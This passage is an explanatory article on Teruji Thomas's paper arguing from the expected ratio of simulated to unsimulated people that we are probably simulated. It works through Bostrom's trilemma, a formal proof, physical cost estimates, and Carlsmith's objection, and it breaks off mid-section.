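# Teruji Thomas's "Simulation Expectation": an argument from the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people

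## Bostrom's simulation argument and what it leaves open

"Simulation Expectation" is a paper by Teruji Thomas, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, about the hypothesis that the world around us is a computer simulation and that we are conscious beings inside it. The hypothesis is prominent in recent philosophy largely because of Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2003 that ordinary scientific beliefs about computing give us reason to take it seriously. Bostrom did not conclude that we probably live in a simulation. Thomas (2024) argues that we probably do, using an argument meant to avoid some well-known objections.

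By "people" Thomas means conscious beings whose experience of the world is much like ours. Simulant people live inside a computer simulation, and non-simulant people live in the ground level of reality, outside any simulation. Simulant people might run simulations of their own, and anyone living in those would also be simulant. Thomas concludes that, on my evidence, I am much more likely to be a simulant person than a non-simulant person, where "I" refers to whoever is weighing the argument. He labels this conclusion Sim. Since Sim is a claim about what the evidence supports, it could be true even if, unknown to any of us, conscious simulations are impossible.

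### The 2003 trilemma

Bostrom's paper, "Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?", takes for granted that experiences like ours could occur in a computer as well as in a brain. Bostrom adds an empirical premise. A civilization that reached technological maturity, a stage he calls posthuman, could run huge numbers of "ancestor simulations", detailed re-creations of its own history with conscious inhabitants, using a tiny part of its resources. He concludes that at least one of these propositions is true:

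1. Almost no civilizations at our level of technology survive to the posthuman stage.
2. Almost no posthuman civilizations take an interest in running ancestor simulations.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

Let p be the fraction of civilizations that become posthuman, and N the average number of ancestor simulations that a posthuman civilization runs. If a simulated history holds about as many people as a real one, then simulated people make up pN / (pN + 1) of the total. For example, if only one civilization in a thousand becomes posthuman, but posthuman civilizations run a million simulations each on average, then pN is 1,000 and the simulated share is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 percent. The share is low only if p or N is very small, and the first two propositions cover those cases.

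Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, corrected this formula, which fails if civilizations that run simulations had far smaller populations beforehand than civilizations that never do. They offered two repairs: to assume that the difference is not astronomically large, or to count only people who share some known feature of our own place in history. (Wehr (2017), in *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, finds further mistakes in both.)

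The third proposition describes the population of the universe. To get from the share of people who are simulants to a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) that we are simulants ourselves, Bostrom needs a rule, which he calls the "bland indifference principle". Under this principle, if a fraction x of all people are simulants, and nothing in our experience tells us which group we belong to, our credence that we are simulants should be x. He supports it with an analogy. Suppose that 60 percent of human beings carry a certain stretch of junk DNA, which makes no observable difference to them. Someone who knows this, and has no other information about whether she carries it, should have a credence of 0.6 that she does.

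The principle concerns a conditional probability. The probability of X given Y, written Pr(X | Y), is the probability that both hold divided by the probability that Y holds. Birch (2012), in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, illustrates the consequence with a person whose credence that one of the first two propositions is true is 0.7. She must give the third at least 0.3 and so, by the indifference principle, must give roughly 0.3 or more to being a simulant.

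That result is surprising, but it falls well short of Sim. Bostrom (2009), in *The Simulation Argument*, restated his aim as showing that at least one of the three propositions is true, without saying which. Thomas gives the name High Ratio to the claim that simulant people greatly outnumber non-simulant people, and reports that Bostrom ends up with a credence of roughly 1/3 in it. If we assume for simplicity that there are hardly any simulant people when High Ratio is false, then a person who shares Bostrom's credence is almost certainly a simulant if High Ratio is true and almost certainly not if it is false. Her overall credence that she is a simulant is therefore about 1/3, which makes being non-simulant twice as likely as being a simulant. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, cites a lower figure from Bostrom, on the order of 20 percent, which would make being non-simulant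 four times as likely.

### The classic argument

Even so, readers have often taken Bostrom to be arguing for Sim, and his paper does suggest an argument for it, which combines the trilemma with some reason to believe High Ratio. Thomas calls this the classic argument but warns that Bostrom does not endorse it. Stating it exactly requires some vocabulary.

Thomas mostly works with odds. The odds of one hypothesis against another are the probability of the first divided by the probability of the second, on the same evidence:

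Odds(F/G | E) = Pr(F | E) / Pr(G | E)

Here F stands for being a simulant person, G for being a non-simulant person, and E for all my evidence. A credence of 1/3 in F and 2/3 in G gives odds of 1/2, but Sim requires odds well above 1. These odds compare only F and G, and I could be neither. For instance, I might be a Boltzmann brain, a conscious brain that formed by chance out of scattered matter and has false memories of a life. Thomas does not count such "freak observers" as people, and he sets aside how likely I am to be one.

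An expected value is the sum of each possible value multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a 1 percent chance of paying $1,000, and otherwise worth nothing, has an expected value of $10, though its holder will almost certainly get nothing. Thomas's replacement for the classic argument uses an expected value, which the classic argument does not.

The arguments also depend on a kind of uncertainty that complete knowledge of the world would not remove. A person could know how many simulant and non-simulant people there are, and what each of their lives is like, without knowing which of them she is. Philosophers call beliefs about which person one is "self-locating". Thomas follows the philosopher David Lewis in treating every proposition as ascribing a property to oneself, so "I am a simulant person" can have a probability like any other claim.

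Thomas introduces the classic argument with the example of a smoker who learns that one smoker in fifteen develops lung cancer and concludes that his own chance is about 1/15. The smoker's reasoning has four steps, each with a counterpart in the classic argument.

| Step | The smoker | The classic argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a reference class, the group within which to count | All smokers | All people |
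| 2. Find the frequency in that group | One in fifteen develops lung cancer | The great majority are simulants (High Ratio) |
| 3. Ask what would follow with no other information | My chance of lung cancer is 1/15 | If I am a person at all, I am almost certainly a simulant |
| 4. Check that my other information has little bearing | Nothing else I know matters much | Nothing else I know tells strongly against being a simulant |

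Thomas finds this pattern clearer in the philosopher Brian Weatherson's 2003 critique and Bostrom's 2005 reply than in Bostrom's original paper. He regards the first step as a matter of stipulation, so any class will do as long as we know something about the frequencies within it and have little further relevant evidence. Elsewhere in the literature on self-location, the choice of reference class is a notorious problem because different choices lead to contradictory answers.

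Step 3 is narrower than the implausible rule that credences should always match observed frequencies. If the only thing I know about myself is that I am a smoker, then within each possible world I am equally likely to be any of its smokers, and if one in fifteen of them develops cancer, my probability of being among those is 1/15. Thomas later states this principle exactly and calls it Calibration. Bostrom relies on much the same idea, so this is not where they disagree.

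The fourth step can fail in ordinary cases. In the first version of the paper, Thomas describes one of 100 patients, who knows the ratio of blood type A to blood type B in the group. If she also knows that blood type is heritable and that her mother had type B, and knows nothing similar about the other patients, she should not just adopt the group's ratio as her odds. It is hard to judge whether we have any comparable clue about being simulants, and Thomas calls the fourth step of the classic argument only "somewhat plausible".

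### Two faults in the case for High Ratio

His main complaint, however, is about the second step, because we do not have much evidence for High Ratio. Bostrom's points about computing concern what a mature civilization could do, but they leave open whether civilizations like ours survive long enough to mature, and whether the survivors would want to simulate their ancestors. Someone who doubts either point can accept the trilemma and still think High Ratio unlikely.

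The other fault is deeper because it concerns evidence we might hope to acquire. Suppose I discovered that the people in my world had created far more simulant people than there are people in my world. This seemingly excellent evidence would support High Ratio only if I live at the ground level, because High Ratio compares simulant people with the inhabitants of that level. If I am a simulant, I have never observed the ground level and have no obvious reason to think it resembles my surroundings. The classic argument therefore relies on evidence that is good only if I live at the ground level, which the argument itself concludes is probably false.

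Thomas credits this line of thought to two earlier critics. Birch calls the attitude behind Bostrom's argument "selective scepticism". Bostrom must hold that science gives us good evidence about the physical limits of computation to defend the trilemma, but that we have no good evidence on whether we are flesh and blood to defend the indifference principle. If we had such evidence, it should settle our credence instead of the share of simulants. Yet we seem to have at least as good access to facts about our own hands as to facts about the limits of computation. Crawford (2013), in *Freak Observers and the Simulation Argument*, raises two objections. One is a parallel argument for the rival conclusion that I am a freak observer. The other, which Thomas cites under the heading of "epistemic instability", is similar to Birch's.

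Birch argues that a simulated observer can be confident that the limits of computation at the ground level allow at least one civilization to run at least one ancestor simulation, but can't be confident of anything more about those limits. Powerful computers in our world would seem to set a minimum for the world outside, because a machine that runs a simulated computer must be at least as powerful as the computer it simulates. Birch answers that the simulators need not build any such computer. They could give a single observer the experience of finding powerful machines, which might take very little computing.

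Bostrom has a reply, which Birch traces to a 2008 list of answers to common questions. If we are in a simulation, the simulation hypothesis is true, whatever we can or cannot know about the outside. If we are not, we can take our evidence about computing at face value, and the trilemma follows. We cannot apply the indifference principle within this second case to conclude that we are probably simulants, because the case assumes that we are not.

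Birch also makes the point more carefully. Bostrom can now say only that if we are non-simulant and the first two propositions are false, then most people are simulants. Birch uses the junk DNA example again to question whether this conditional obliges us to think that we are probably simulants ourselves. In this version, a person hears that 60 percent of people carry the sequence, and also that only non-carriers can rely on the figure they hear. Birch sees no reason why that person's credence in being a carrier should be at least 0.6.

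The arithmetic is less favourable to Birch than his example suggests. Suppose she initially thinks it equally likely that 60 percent or 10 percent of people are carriers. By the indifference principle, the probability that she is a carrier and the figure is 60 percent is 0.30, and the probability that she is a carrier and the figure is 10 percent is 0.05. The corresponding probabilities for being a non-carrier are 0.20 and 0.45. The statement "if I am a non-carrier, the figure is 60 percent" rules out only the case where she is a non-carrier and the figure is 10 percent. The carrier cases make up 0.35 of the remaining 0.55, so her probability of being a carrier is now about 64 percent, which is more than 60.

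Her credence drops only when we consider how she got the information. If carriers hear one of ten figures at random, including 60 percent, a carrier has a one in ten chance of hearing that figure, while a non-carrier in a population with 60 percent carriers is certain to hear it. The probability that she is a carrier then falls to about 15 percent. Birch's objection to the reply thus depends on whether simulants would be much less likely than non-simulant people to have evidence like ours, which concerns the fourth step of the argument.

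The objection still holds against the classic argument, which needs High Ratio as an outright premise. Thomas accepts this and replaces High Ratio with High Expectation, a claim about the expected ratio of simulant to non-simulant people, conditional on my being non-simulant. If I am non-simulant, my ordinary evidence does describe the ground level.

### Versions of the paper

The paper's content changed over several versions. The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, issued the first as a working paper in September 2021. Thomas (2021) used the blood-type example instead of the smoker, used the name Indifference for the principle he now calls Calibration, and stated his main result in two forms with different conditions. In a revision of May 2022, whose cover still carried the 2021 date, Thomas added the classic argument under that name, the smoker, and a worked numerical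 example, and reduced the main result to a single form. In May 2023 he revised the abstract to say that similar arguments apply to Boltzmann brains and to mention how far his own argument depends on the view that evidence is a matter of how things appear to us. *Erkenntnis*, a philosophy journal, received the paper in August 2023 and published the final text on 9 December 2024.

The most visible change between versions is in what Thomas says about our finding many simulations running in our own world, or being about to run them ourselves. In 2021 he urged caution about assuming that this would raise the odds that we are simulants. From May 2022 onward he says he refutes the idea that it must raise them. His reasoning is nearly the same for both statements, and in every version he concludes that the odds need not go up, which leaves open that they sometimes would.

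## How Thomas derives the odds from an expected ratio

Thomas's argument has an empirical premise, High Expectation, and two premises about evidence, Calibration and Admissibility. All three refer to a reference class, which for Thomas is roughly the people who live on minor variants of 21st-century Earth. R stands for belonging to that class. As before, F stands for being a simulant person, G for being a non-simulant person, and E for all my evidence. Rat is the ratio of simulant to non-simulant people in the class, and Exp stands for expected value.

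### The premises

High Expectation is the claim that the expected ratio is high if I am a non-simulant person. In symbols, the following quantity is high, where the sum covers every value r that the ratio could take:

Exp(Rat | E & G) = Σ r × Pr(Rat = r | E & G)

This differs from High Ratio in three ways. It is conditional on my being non-simulant, which is how Thomas avoids Birch's objection. It concerns an expected value, which can be high even when the actual ratio is almost certainly zero. And it covers only people in the reference class.

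Calibration connects ratios with odds. If all I know is that I am in the class and that its ratio is r, my odds of being a simulant person are r:

Odds(F/G | R & Rat = r) = r

Thomas adds that the count should give more weight to people who spend longer in the class, since I can be unsure when I am as well as who I am. The descriptions must also be neutral, which rules out words like "me". For example, even if all I know is that I am a person and that one person in eight billion is me, I can be certain that I am me.

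In fact I know much more than that I am in the class. Admissibility is the premise that the rest of my evidence changes neither the odds nor the expected ratio:

(i) Odds(F/G | E) = Odds(F/G | R)

(ii) Exp(Rat | E & G) = Exp(Rat | R & G)

Whether any class meets both conditions and still has a high expected ratio is a separate question.

### The 10-to-1 example

From Calibration alone, Thomas proves a result about someone who knows only that she is in the class. He calls it Calibration*:

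Odds(F/G | R) ≥ Exp(Rat | R & G)

Thomas illustrates the derivation with a simple case. Suppose that, if I am non-simulant, there is a 0.9 probability that the class contains no simulant people (call this A) and a 0.1 probability that it contains 100 simulant people for every non-simulant person (call this B). The expected ratio is then 0 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.1 = 10. To find the odds, Thomas gives a weight of 1 to the possibility that B is true and I am non-simulant, and compares the other possibilities with it.

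| Possibility | Weight | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A is true and I am non-simulant | 9 | If I am non-simulant, A is nine times as likely as B |
| B is true and I am non-simulant | 1 | Starting point |
| B is true and I am a simulant | 100 | By Calibration, the odds are 100 if B is true |

Being a simulant has a weight of 100 and being a non-simulant has a weight of 10, so the odds that you are a simulant are 10 to 1, a probability of about 91 percent.

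If I do not assume that I am non-simulant, B has 101 of the 110 parts of the total weight, or a probability of about 92 percent. So a person who accepts this reasoning cannot be confident that she is a simulant and also doubt that simulants are the majority in her class. She can doubt it only if she assumes that she is non-simulant.

By contrast, someone who shares Bostrom's credence of 1/3 in a high ratio gives B an overall probability of 1/3 and A a probability of 2/3. If B is true, only one person in 101 is non-simulant. The probability that B is true and she is non-simulant is therefore 1/303, while the probability of A is 202/303. Conditional on her being non-simulant, B has a probability of 1/203, and the expected ratio is about 1/2. Calibration* holds for her too, but it gives her odds of only about 1/2 that she is a simulant. Thomas's argument reaches Sim only if our ordinary evidence,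 on the assumption that we are non-simulant, supports a probability for B closer to one in ten than to one in two hundred.

### The proof

The general proof, from the appendix to the published paper, uses only Calibration and the definition of conditional probability.

1. My probability of being a simulant is at least the sum of the probabilities of being a simulant in a class with each particular ratio:

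   Pr(F | R) ≥ Σ Pr(F & Rat = r | R)

2. Take one term of this sum. By the definition of conditional probability,

   Pr(F & Rat = r | R) = Pr(F | R & Rat = r) × Pr(Rat = r | R)

3. By Calibration, being a simulant is r times as likely as being non-simulant when the ratio is r:

   Pr(F | R & Rat = r) = r × Pr(G | R & Rat = r)

4. Substitute this into line 2:

   Pr(F & Rat = r | R) = r × Pr(G | R & Rat = r) × Pr(Rat = r | R)

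5. The last two factors multiply to Pr(G & Rat = r | R), which also equals Pr(Rat = r | R & G) × Pr(G | R). Hence

   Pr(F & Rat = r | R) = r × Pr(Rat = r | R & G) × Pr(G | R)

6. Add up these terms for all values of r. By the definition of an expected value, the total is

   Exp(Rat | R & G) × Pr(G | R)

7. By line 1, Pr(F | R) is at least this total. Dividing both sides by Pr(G | R) gives Calibration*.

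The condition that I am non-simulant appears at line 5. It follows from expressing the probability of being a simulant as a multiple of the probability of being non-simulant, so Thomas does not have to assume it.

Line 1 is an inequality because a class with simulant people but no non-simulant people has no ratio. Simulators might, for instance, invent a 21st-century Earth unlike anything in their own past. Such a world adds to Pr(F | R) because I could be a simulant in it, but it adds nothing to the expected ratio because the class has no non-simulant member I could be. If such worlds had a weight of 50 in the example, the odds would rise to 150 against 10, or 15 to 1, while the expected ratio would still be 10.

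### Expected ratios and expected numbers

An expected ratio can differ from the ratio of the expected numbers. Suppose a fair coin decides between two histories. After heads, the class contains 100 simulants and one non-simulant, and after tails it contains no simulants and 1,000 non-simulants. The expected ratio of simulants to non-simulants is 50, the average of 100 and 0. But the expected numbers are 50 simulants and 500.5 non-simulants, a ratio of about 0.1.

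The expected ratio that matters for Thomas depends on how likely each history is if I am non-simulant. Calibration determines only how I should divide my credence within a history, and philosophers disagree about whether I should also favour histories with more people like me. If I give each history a probability of 1/2 on learning that I am in the class, regardless of its population, the expected ratio for a non-simulant person is about 0.98. If I instead weight each history by the number of people it has in the class, the expected ratio is about 0.1, the same as the ratio of expected numbers.

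Thomas's *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (2021) and Azhar, Guth and Namjoo's *Probabilistic inference in very large universes* (2026) both defend a weighting of this second sort. Calibration* holds on either approach, and in this example the odds equal the expected ratio on both. But a person needs some view about which approach is right before she can calculate the expected ratio.

### From the class to all my evidence

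Admissibility turns Calibration* into a result about my actual situation. Clause (i) replaces the odds given R with the odds given E, and clause (ii) does the same for the expected ratio:

Odds(F/G | E) ≥ Exp(Rat | E & G)

If High Expectation is true, the right-hand side is high. The odds are therefore high too, which is Sim.

Neither clause is likely to hold exactly. In the appendix to the 2021 version, Thomas measures how far each one fails:

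α = Odds(F/G | E) / Odds(F/G | R)

β = Exp(Rat | E & G) / Exp(Rat | R & G)

The number α is a Bayes factor: how many times more likely my further evidence is if I am a simulant member of the class than if I am a non-simulant member. The number β is the factor by which that evidence changes the expected ratio. Substituting both into Calibration* gives a more general bound:

Odds(F/G | E) ≥ (α/β) × Exp(Rat | E & G)

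When Admissibility holds exactly, α and β are both 1. Suppose instead that β is 1 but my further evidence is half as likely for a simulant. If the expected ratio is 10, the odds are then at least 5. If the evidence is one-twentieth as likely for a simulant, the bound falls to 1/2 and no longer supports Sim. With an expected ratio of a million, the same evidence would still leave odds of at least 50,000.

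The 2021 appendix also contains a bound that uses a single number, λ. For each possible ratio, Thomas compares how likely simulant and non-simulant members of a class with that ratio are to have my evidence. If all of these Bayes factors are at least λ, the odds are at least λ times the expected ratio. He prefers α and β because a condition on every possible ratio is stricter than the argument needs.

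### Is Calibration true?

Like the third step of the smoker's reasoning, Calibration depends on indifference between the positions I might occupy within one world. Thomas mostly relies on the intuitive appeal of this idea, but he also cites Elga's argument in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*.

In Elga's example, Al goes to sleep knowing that researchers will toss a coin with a 10 percent chance of heads and, either way, make an exact duplicate of him. Both wake the next morning in indistinguishable states. Since the toss doesn't affect which of them he is, Al should regard "tails, and I am Al" as nine times as likely as "heads, and I am Al". Elga then imagines a variant in which only Al wakes after heads and only the duplicate wakes after tails. Elga argues that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin and should still give heads 10 percent. This makes "tails, and I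 am the duplicate" nine times as likely as "heads, and I am Al". Both tails possibilities are therefore nine times as likely as the same heads possibility, so in the original case Al should consider them equally likely.

Elga's principle covers only people in the same world whose experiences are indistinguishable. People on variants of 21st-century Earth have very different experiences, so Thomas needs a broader principle. *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* (Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a weak principle, for people with the same evidence, from a strong one that gives every position in a world the same probability before any evidence. The weak principle would let me give almost no credence to being a brain in a vat whose experience no ordinary person exactly shares. I could treat being a simulant the same way, so Thomas needs something close to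 the strong principle, at least within his class.

Dogramaci and colleagues explore an alternative to it, a built-in bias against positions in which I would be massively deceived. One attraction is that I could believe both that the universe contains very many simulated duplicates of me and that I am an ordinary person. Suppose simulants count as deceived, and each deceived position gets a tenth of the probability of an undeceived one. In a class with ratio r, the odds of being a simulant are then r/10 instead of r. The same factor applies throughout Thomas's proof, so the 10-to-1 example yields even odds. A large enough expected ratio would outweigh any fixed bias.

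The bias also has awkward results for chance. Imagine a world with one undeceived person on Monday and, after a fair coin toss, another person on Tuesday, who is deceived if the coin landed heads and undeceived if it landed tails. Someone who knows that it is Monday should surely give heads a probability of 1/2. If a deceived position gets one tenth the weight of an undeceived one, the two heads positions then have weights of 1 and 0.1, and the two tails positions have weights of 1 each. So before any evidence about the day, the probability of heads is only about 35 percent.

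Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, doubts that our credences about who we are have exact values. He distinguishes risk, as with a roulette spin, from uncertainty, as with a nuclear attack on an American city this century, where we have no good basis for an exact probability. He thinks Al's question about whether he is the duplicate involves uncertainty. Treating the two possibilities alike requires only that Al give both the same range, such as 0.4 to 0.6. Weatherson also rejects Elga's claim that the person who wakes must keep his credence in heads at 10 percent. He argues that having no reason to raise or lower a credence is not a reason to keep it the same.

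If Weatherson is right, Calibration fails as an exact equation, but how much this weakens Thomas's argument depends on how wide the ranges of credence are. If my odds of being a simulant are always at least half the ratio, the steps of the proof still give odds of at least half the expected ratio. If my credence could be anything from 0 to 1, the proof gives no useful bound.

Thomas defends indifference by starting from objective chance rather than symmetry. He holds that credences should match the known chances whenever a person's evidence picks out exactly one person and time in each possible world. Suppose a world contains one position (a person at a time) if a fair coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. Someone who knows she is either in the heads position or in one particular tails position should give each a probability of 1/2. The same holds for the other tails position. Each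 tails position is therefore as likely as the heads position, so the two tails positions are equally likely.

Thomas says that Weatherson's worry about imprecision does not apply directly to this argument. But the argument depends on a step much like Elga's claim about the person who wakes, and Weatherson rejects that claim. The argument also applies directly only where the chances are known. Thomas only sketches an extension to other cases, such as a choice between scientific theories.

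Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, objects more radically that I may rationally divide my credence between positions in one world in any way that obeys the laws of probability. A person who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is can consider the bodily processes that determine how long she sleeps. But no process puts me into one of two duplicates rather than the other, so my credence has nothing comparable to reflect. Adlam concludes that even if most people with my experiences are simulations, I may have either a high or a low credence that I am one.

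Against views like this, Azhar and colleagues argue that if a theory of the universe is correct, treating oneself as a random pick from the observers in one's subjective state maximizes the expected fraction of observers who predict correctly. Adlam replies to arguments of this type that choosing whose success to count already fixes the credences. Adlam accepts that, on this position, someone who knows that exactly one of 1,000 indistinguishable people is a simulation would not have to be close to certain that she is one of the other 999, but this is a considerable drawback.

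Adlam argues in a footnote that the ratio matters much less for reference classes like Thomas's, whose members have different experiences, because each member can ask directly whether her own experiences are compatible with being in a simulation. Thomas accounts for that question through α, but α only adjusts the odds for someone who knows nothing except that she is in the class. Such a person cannot tell its members apart, so the main objection still applies to Thomas's starting point.

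### The assumption of a finite population

Thomas assumes that the reference class is finite. If I am a non-simulant member, the class contains at least one non-simulant person, so the ratio of simulant to non-simulant people is finite. A class with infinitely many of both has no such ratio, and Calibration does not apply to it. Thomas calls the assumption non-trivial and cites Dorr and Arntzenius's *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures* (2016) on the wider problems that infinite populations create for reasoning from frequencies.

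In Weatherson's example of these problems, Morgan learns that she is one of infinitely many duplicates, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. If she gives every number the same positive credence, however small, the total exceeds 1. If she gives every number zero credence, the total is zero, although she is certain that she has some number. To be indifferent, she must therefore abandon countable additivity, the standard rule that the probabilities of mutually exclusive possibilities in an infinite list add up to the probability that one of them is true.

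In another of his examples, a villain rolls a die and tortures his prisoner on a six. On any other result he releases the prisoner, makes two duplicates, and rolls again to decide the fate of both, doubling the number each time until a six comes up. Each person faces a one in six chance of torture. But whenever the process stops, more than half of the people involved are in the final group, which is tortured, so indifference seems to make torture more likely than not. The process has zero probability of running forever, but Weatherson concludes that even this remote possibility of infinitely many duplicates is enough to cause trouble for indifference.

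Even if the argument is restricted to finite classes, the expected ratio can still be infinite. Suppose that, if I am non-simulant, the ratio has a 1/2 probability of being 2, a 1/4 probability of being 4, a 1/8 probability of being 8, and so on without end. Each of these possibilities adds 1 to the expected ratio, so it is infinite. By the inequality in the proof, my probability of being non-simulant, given only that I am in the class, would have to be zero.

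## Is the expected ratio really high?

High Expectation depends on how many 21st-century people our descendants might simulate if we live at the ground level. Thomas only sketches the case for it, and he takes his main figure from Bostrom. Bostrom estimated that a computer with the mass of a planet could simulate the whole mental history of humankind in one second with less than a millionth of its processing power. Using all its power for an hour, one such computer could simulate more than 3.6 billion histories, each with its own 21st century. Bostrom added that a posthuman civilization might build a vast number of these computers.

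Thomas accepts that our descendants may well not want to do this. But it would take so few of their resources that they might do it on a whim, and even a small probability is enough for his argument. If ours is the only 21st-century Earth at the ground level, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that our descendants use one machine in this way for an hour, the expected ratio is about 3,600.

### What a simulation would cost

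Vazza (2025) argues in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* that no universe with our physics could simulate ours. He combines a limit on how much information a region of space can hold with the minimum energy a computer needs to erase one bit, and applies both to three cases. "Full detail" here means down to the Planck length, about 10^-33 cm.

| Simulated system | Information | Minimum energy to encode it | What that energy amounts to |
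|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe, full detail | 3.5 × 10^124 bits | 8.9 × 10^108 erg | About 3 × 10^30 times the energy in the visible universe |
| Earth, full detail | 9.8 × 10^74 bits | About 3 × 10^59 erg | All the stars of a globular cluster converted into energy |
| Earth, low resolution | 1.65 × 10^51 bits | 4.3 × 10^35 erg | The Sun's output for about two minutes |

The low-resolution case is the most favourable to simulators. High-energy neutrinos from other galaxies pass through the Earth and reach our detectors, so Vazza requires the simulation to resolve lengths of about 10^-21 cm throughout the planet's interior. An advanced civilization might store that much data, but it could not process the data fast enough. Even with a black hole as the computer, which Vazza treats as the fastest possible design, one second of simulated time would take between about 1.3 million and 100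 million years to compute. (The paper gives the lower figure as 14 million years, which does not match its figure of 4.2 × 10^13 seconds.) Vazza also tries much coarser time steps, equal to the shortest interval anyone has measured directly. A simulated second then takes between 40 seconds and three hours, but running the simulation in real time would take about as much power as a collision between galaxy clusters or a bright quasar.

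Vazza allows that a universe with very different physical constants could run such a simulation. This leaves a large gap in an argument that we are not simulated, but it doesn't help Thomas. High Expectation concerns what our descendants would do if our world is the ground level, so they would have to work with the physics we observe. If simulations had to meet Vazza's standard, the empirical case for High Expectation would be weak.

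Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, replies that the simulators don't have to meet it. A simulation needs only enough detail to seem real to the people inside. The simulators could leave out very small or distant objects and fill them in when someone looks or runs an experiment, much as some video games generate scenery when a player gets there. For example, they would have to make a neutrino detector show plausible readings, but they wouldn't have to track a neutrino through the planet.

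Edge and Brown (2026) make a similar case in a commentary on Vazza's paper in the same journal, *Frontiers in Physics*. In an accompanying post, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they add that Vazza gives simulations of experience only one paragraph. He suggests there that keeping many people's observations consistent would quickly become as demanding as simulating the planet, and they object that he doesn't show this. They are right that his figures don't establish it, but we still don't know how demanding it would be to keep those observations consistent.

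This kind of uncertainty does limited damage to High Expectation. Someone who is 99 percent sure that experience cannot be simulated with little computing power should divide the expected ratio by 100, which in the example above still leaves 36. For this doubt alone to bring the ratio below 1, she would have to be more than 99.97 percent sure.

Doubts about simulators' motives also have less force against High Expectation, because it concerns our own descendants and we have at least some evidence about what human beings find interesting. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks why we should assume anything about the aims of the people running a simulation, or even that there are such people, since random fluctuations of matter might have produced the computer. That is a fair question about whoever might be simulating us.

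### Carlsmith's objection

A different objection, from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, is that we may not be able to keep our ordinary estimates once we accept the reasoning behind the simulation argument. He first raised it against the 2021 version of Thomas's paper in an informal essay, and returned to the subject in his doctoral thesis. No one seems to have published a reply to the final version, so Carlsmith's objection is still the most direct challenge to High Expectation.

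He compares three hypotheses, to which we can give names:

- **Creators:** We are non-simulant, and humanity goes on to create a vast number of simulants.
- **Created:** Humanity creates a vast number of simulants, and we are among them.
- **Neither:** We are non-simulant, and humanity never creates many simulants.

Suppose the vast number is a million simulants for every non-simulant person. By Calibration, Created must be a million times as likely as Creators. On our ordinary picture of the world, Creators is less likely than Neither, but by a factor of far less than a million. Created is therefore far more likely than the other two together, so we are almost certainly simulants.

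Carlsmith objects to the use of the ordinary picture. Imagine someone who has never thought about simulations and gives Creators a probability of 1 percent and Neither 99 percent. She then learns that Created must be a million times as likely as Creators. She can't keep Creators at 1 percent, because Created would then need a probability above 100 percent. Thomas would have her keep Creators and Neither in the proportion of 1 to 99, which makes Created about 99.99 percent likely. She could instead leave Neither at 99 percent and divide the remaining 1 percent between the other two, which puts Creators at about one in 100 million. Carlsmith finds a drastic cut to Creators much more attractive than near certainty about being a simulant.

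He thinks Thomas accepts the classic argument's lesson and then ignores it. The lesson is that it is hardly ever reasonable to think that one is a non-simulant person in a world full of simulants. Someone who accepts this should not go on treating Creators as a serious possibility, even assuming that she is non-simulant.

Calibration* makes the point exact. Read from right to left, it puts a ceiling on the expected ratio:

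Exp(Rat | R & G) ≤ Odds(F/G | R)

If Admissibility holds, the same ceiling applies given all my evidence. A person who is 90 percent sure that she is non-simulant, and gives the other 10 percent to being a simulant, has odds of 1/9 on being a simulant, so she cannot consistently expect a ratio above 1/9. She must also think that, if she is non-simulant, the probability of a million simulants per non-simulant person is at most one in nine million. The inequality is compatible with both Thomas's inference from a high expected ratio to high odds and Carlsmith's inference from low odds to a low expected ratio.

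To show what is wrong with Thomas's direction, Carlsmith describes a world in which simulations seem extremely unlikely. Its scientists believe that the universe is finite and contains no life except humans, that simulations would take more resources than any civilization could have, and that brains work by quantum processes that have free will. The world government has committed never to run a simulation, and everyone is horrified by the idea. A giant asteroid is heading for Earth and will almost certainly kill everyone. Even if humanity survives it, scientists are confident that vacuum collapse will destroy all life within a few centuries.

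The best forecasters in this world, assuming they are not simulants, still allow a tiny chance that all this evidence is misleading and that humanity will create an immense number of simulants. Carlsmith writes of "zillions", but suppose there is a one-in-a-trillion chance of a trillion trillion simulants per non-simulant. The expected ratio is then a trillion, so by Thomas's argument the inhabitants should be practically certain they are simulants. Carlsmith asks whether the agency in charge of stopping the asteroid can now relax, and thinks it plainly can't.

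He compares this with Pascal's mugging, a problem for people who choose whatever has the highest expected value. A stranger promises an enormous reward in return for your wallet. However unlikely the stranger is to pay, if the reward is large enough, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. In Carlsmith's "epistemic" version, a huge number of simulants replaces the huge reward, and the victim gives up a belief instead of a wallet.

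The comparison is weaker for our actual situation than for Carlsmith's imaginary one. Thomas needs a probability that is "not too small", and a person who thinks there is a 1 percent chance that our descendants will run simulations is not relying on an extremely unlikely possibility. Physics at the ground level also limits the number of simulants. But the same inference leads to near certainty in the imaginary world, so anyone who accepts it in our case must either accept that result too or explain how the cases differ. One possible explanation is that the probability of an outcome should fall at least as fast as the number of simulants in it grows. Carlsmith mentions such a penalty, and nothing in the simulation argument counts against it.

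Carlsmith accepts the argument in a conditional form: if Calibration's demand is right, then either we are simulants or Creators is practically ruled out even on the assumption that we are non-simulant. He admits that ruling out Creators is strange, because it draws a confident conclusion about humanity's future from the armchair, but he finds this less presumptuous than the alternative. His thesis, *A Stranger Priority?* (2022), reaches a milder verdict, that we need not accept Thomas's conclusion but should be cautious about keeping common-sense credences conditional on being non-simulant. He considers several ways of adjusting these credences and finds problems with each.

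### Two readings of a 10 percent estimate

The dispute is ultimately about how to interpret a forecast. Suppose a careful forecaster gives a 10 percent probability that there are 100 simulants for every non-simulant person in the class (B, as before) and a 90 percent probability that there are no simulants (A). The 10 percent could be her probability for B on the assumption that she is non-simulant, or her overall probability for B.

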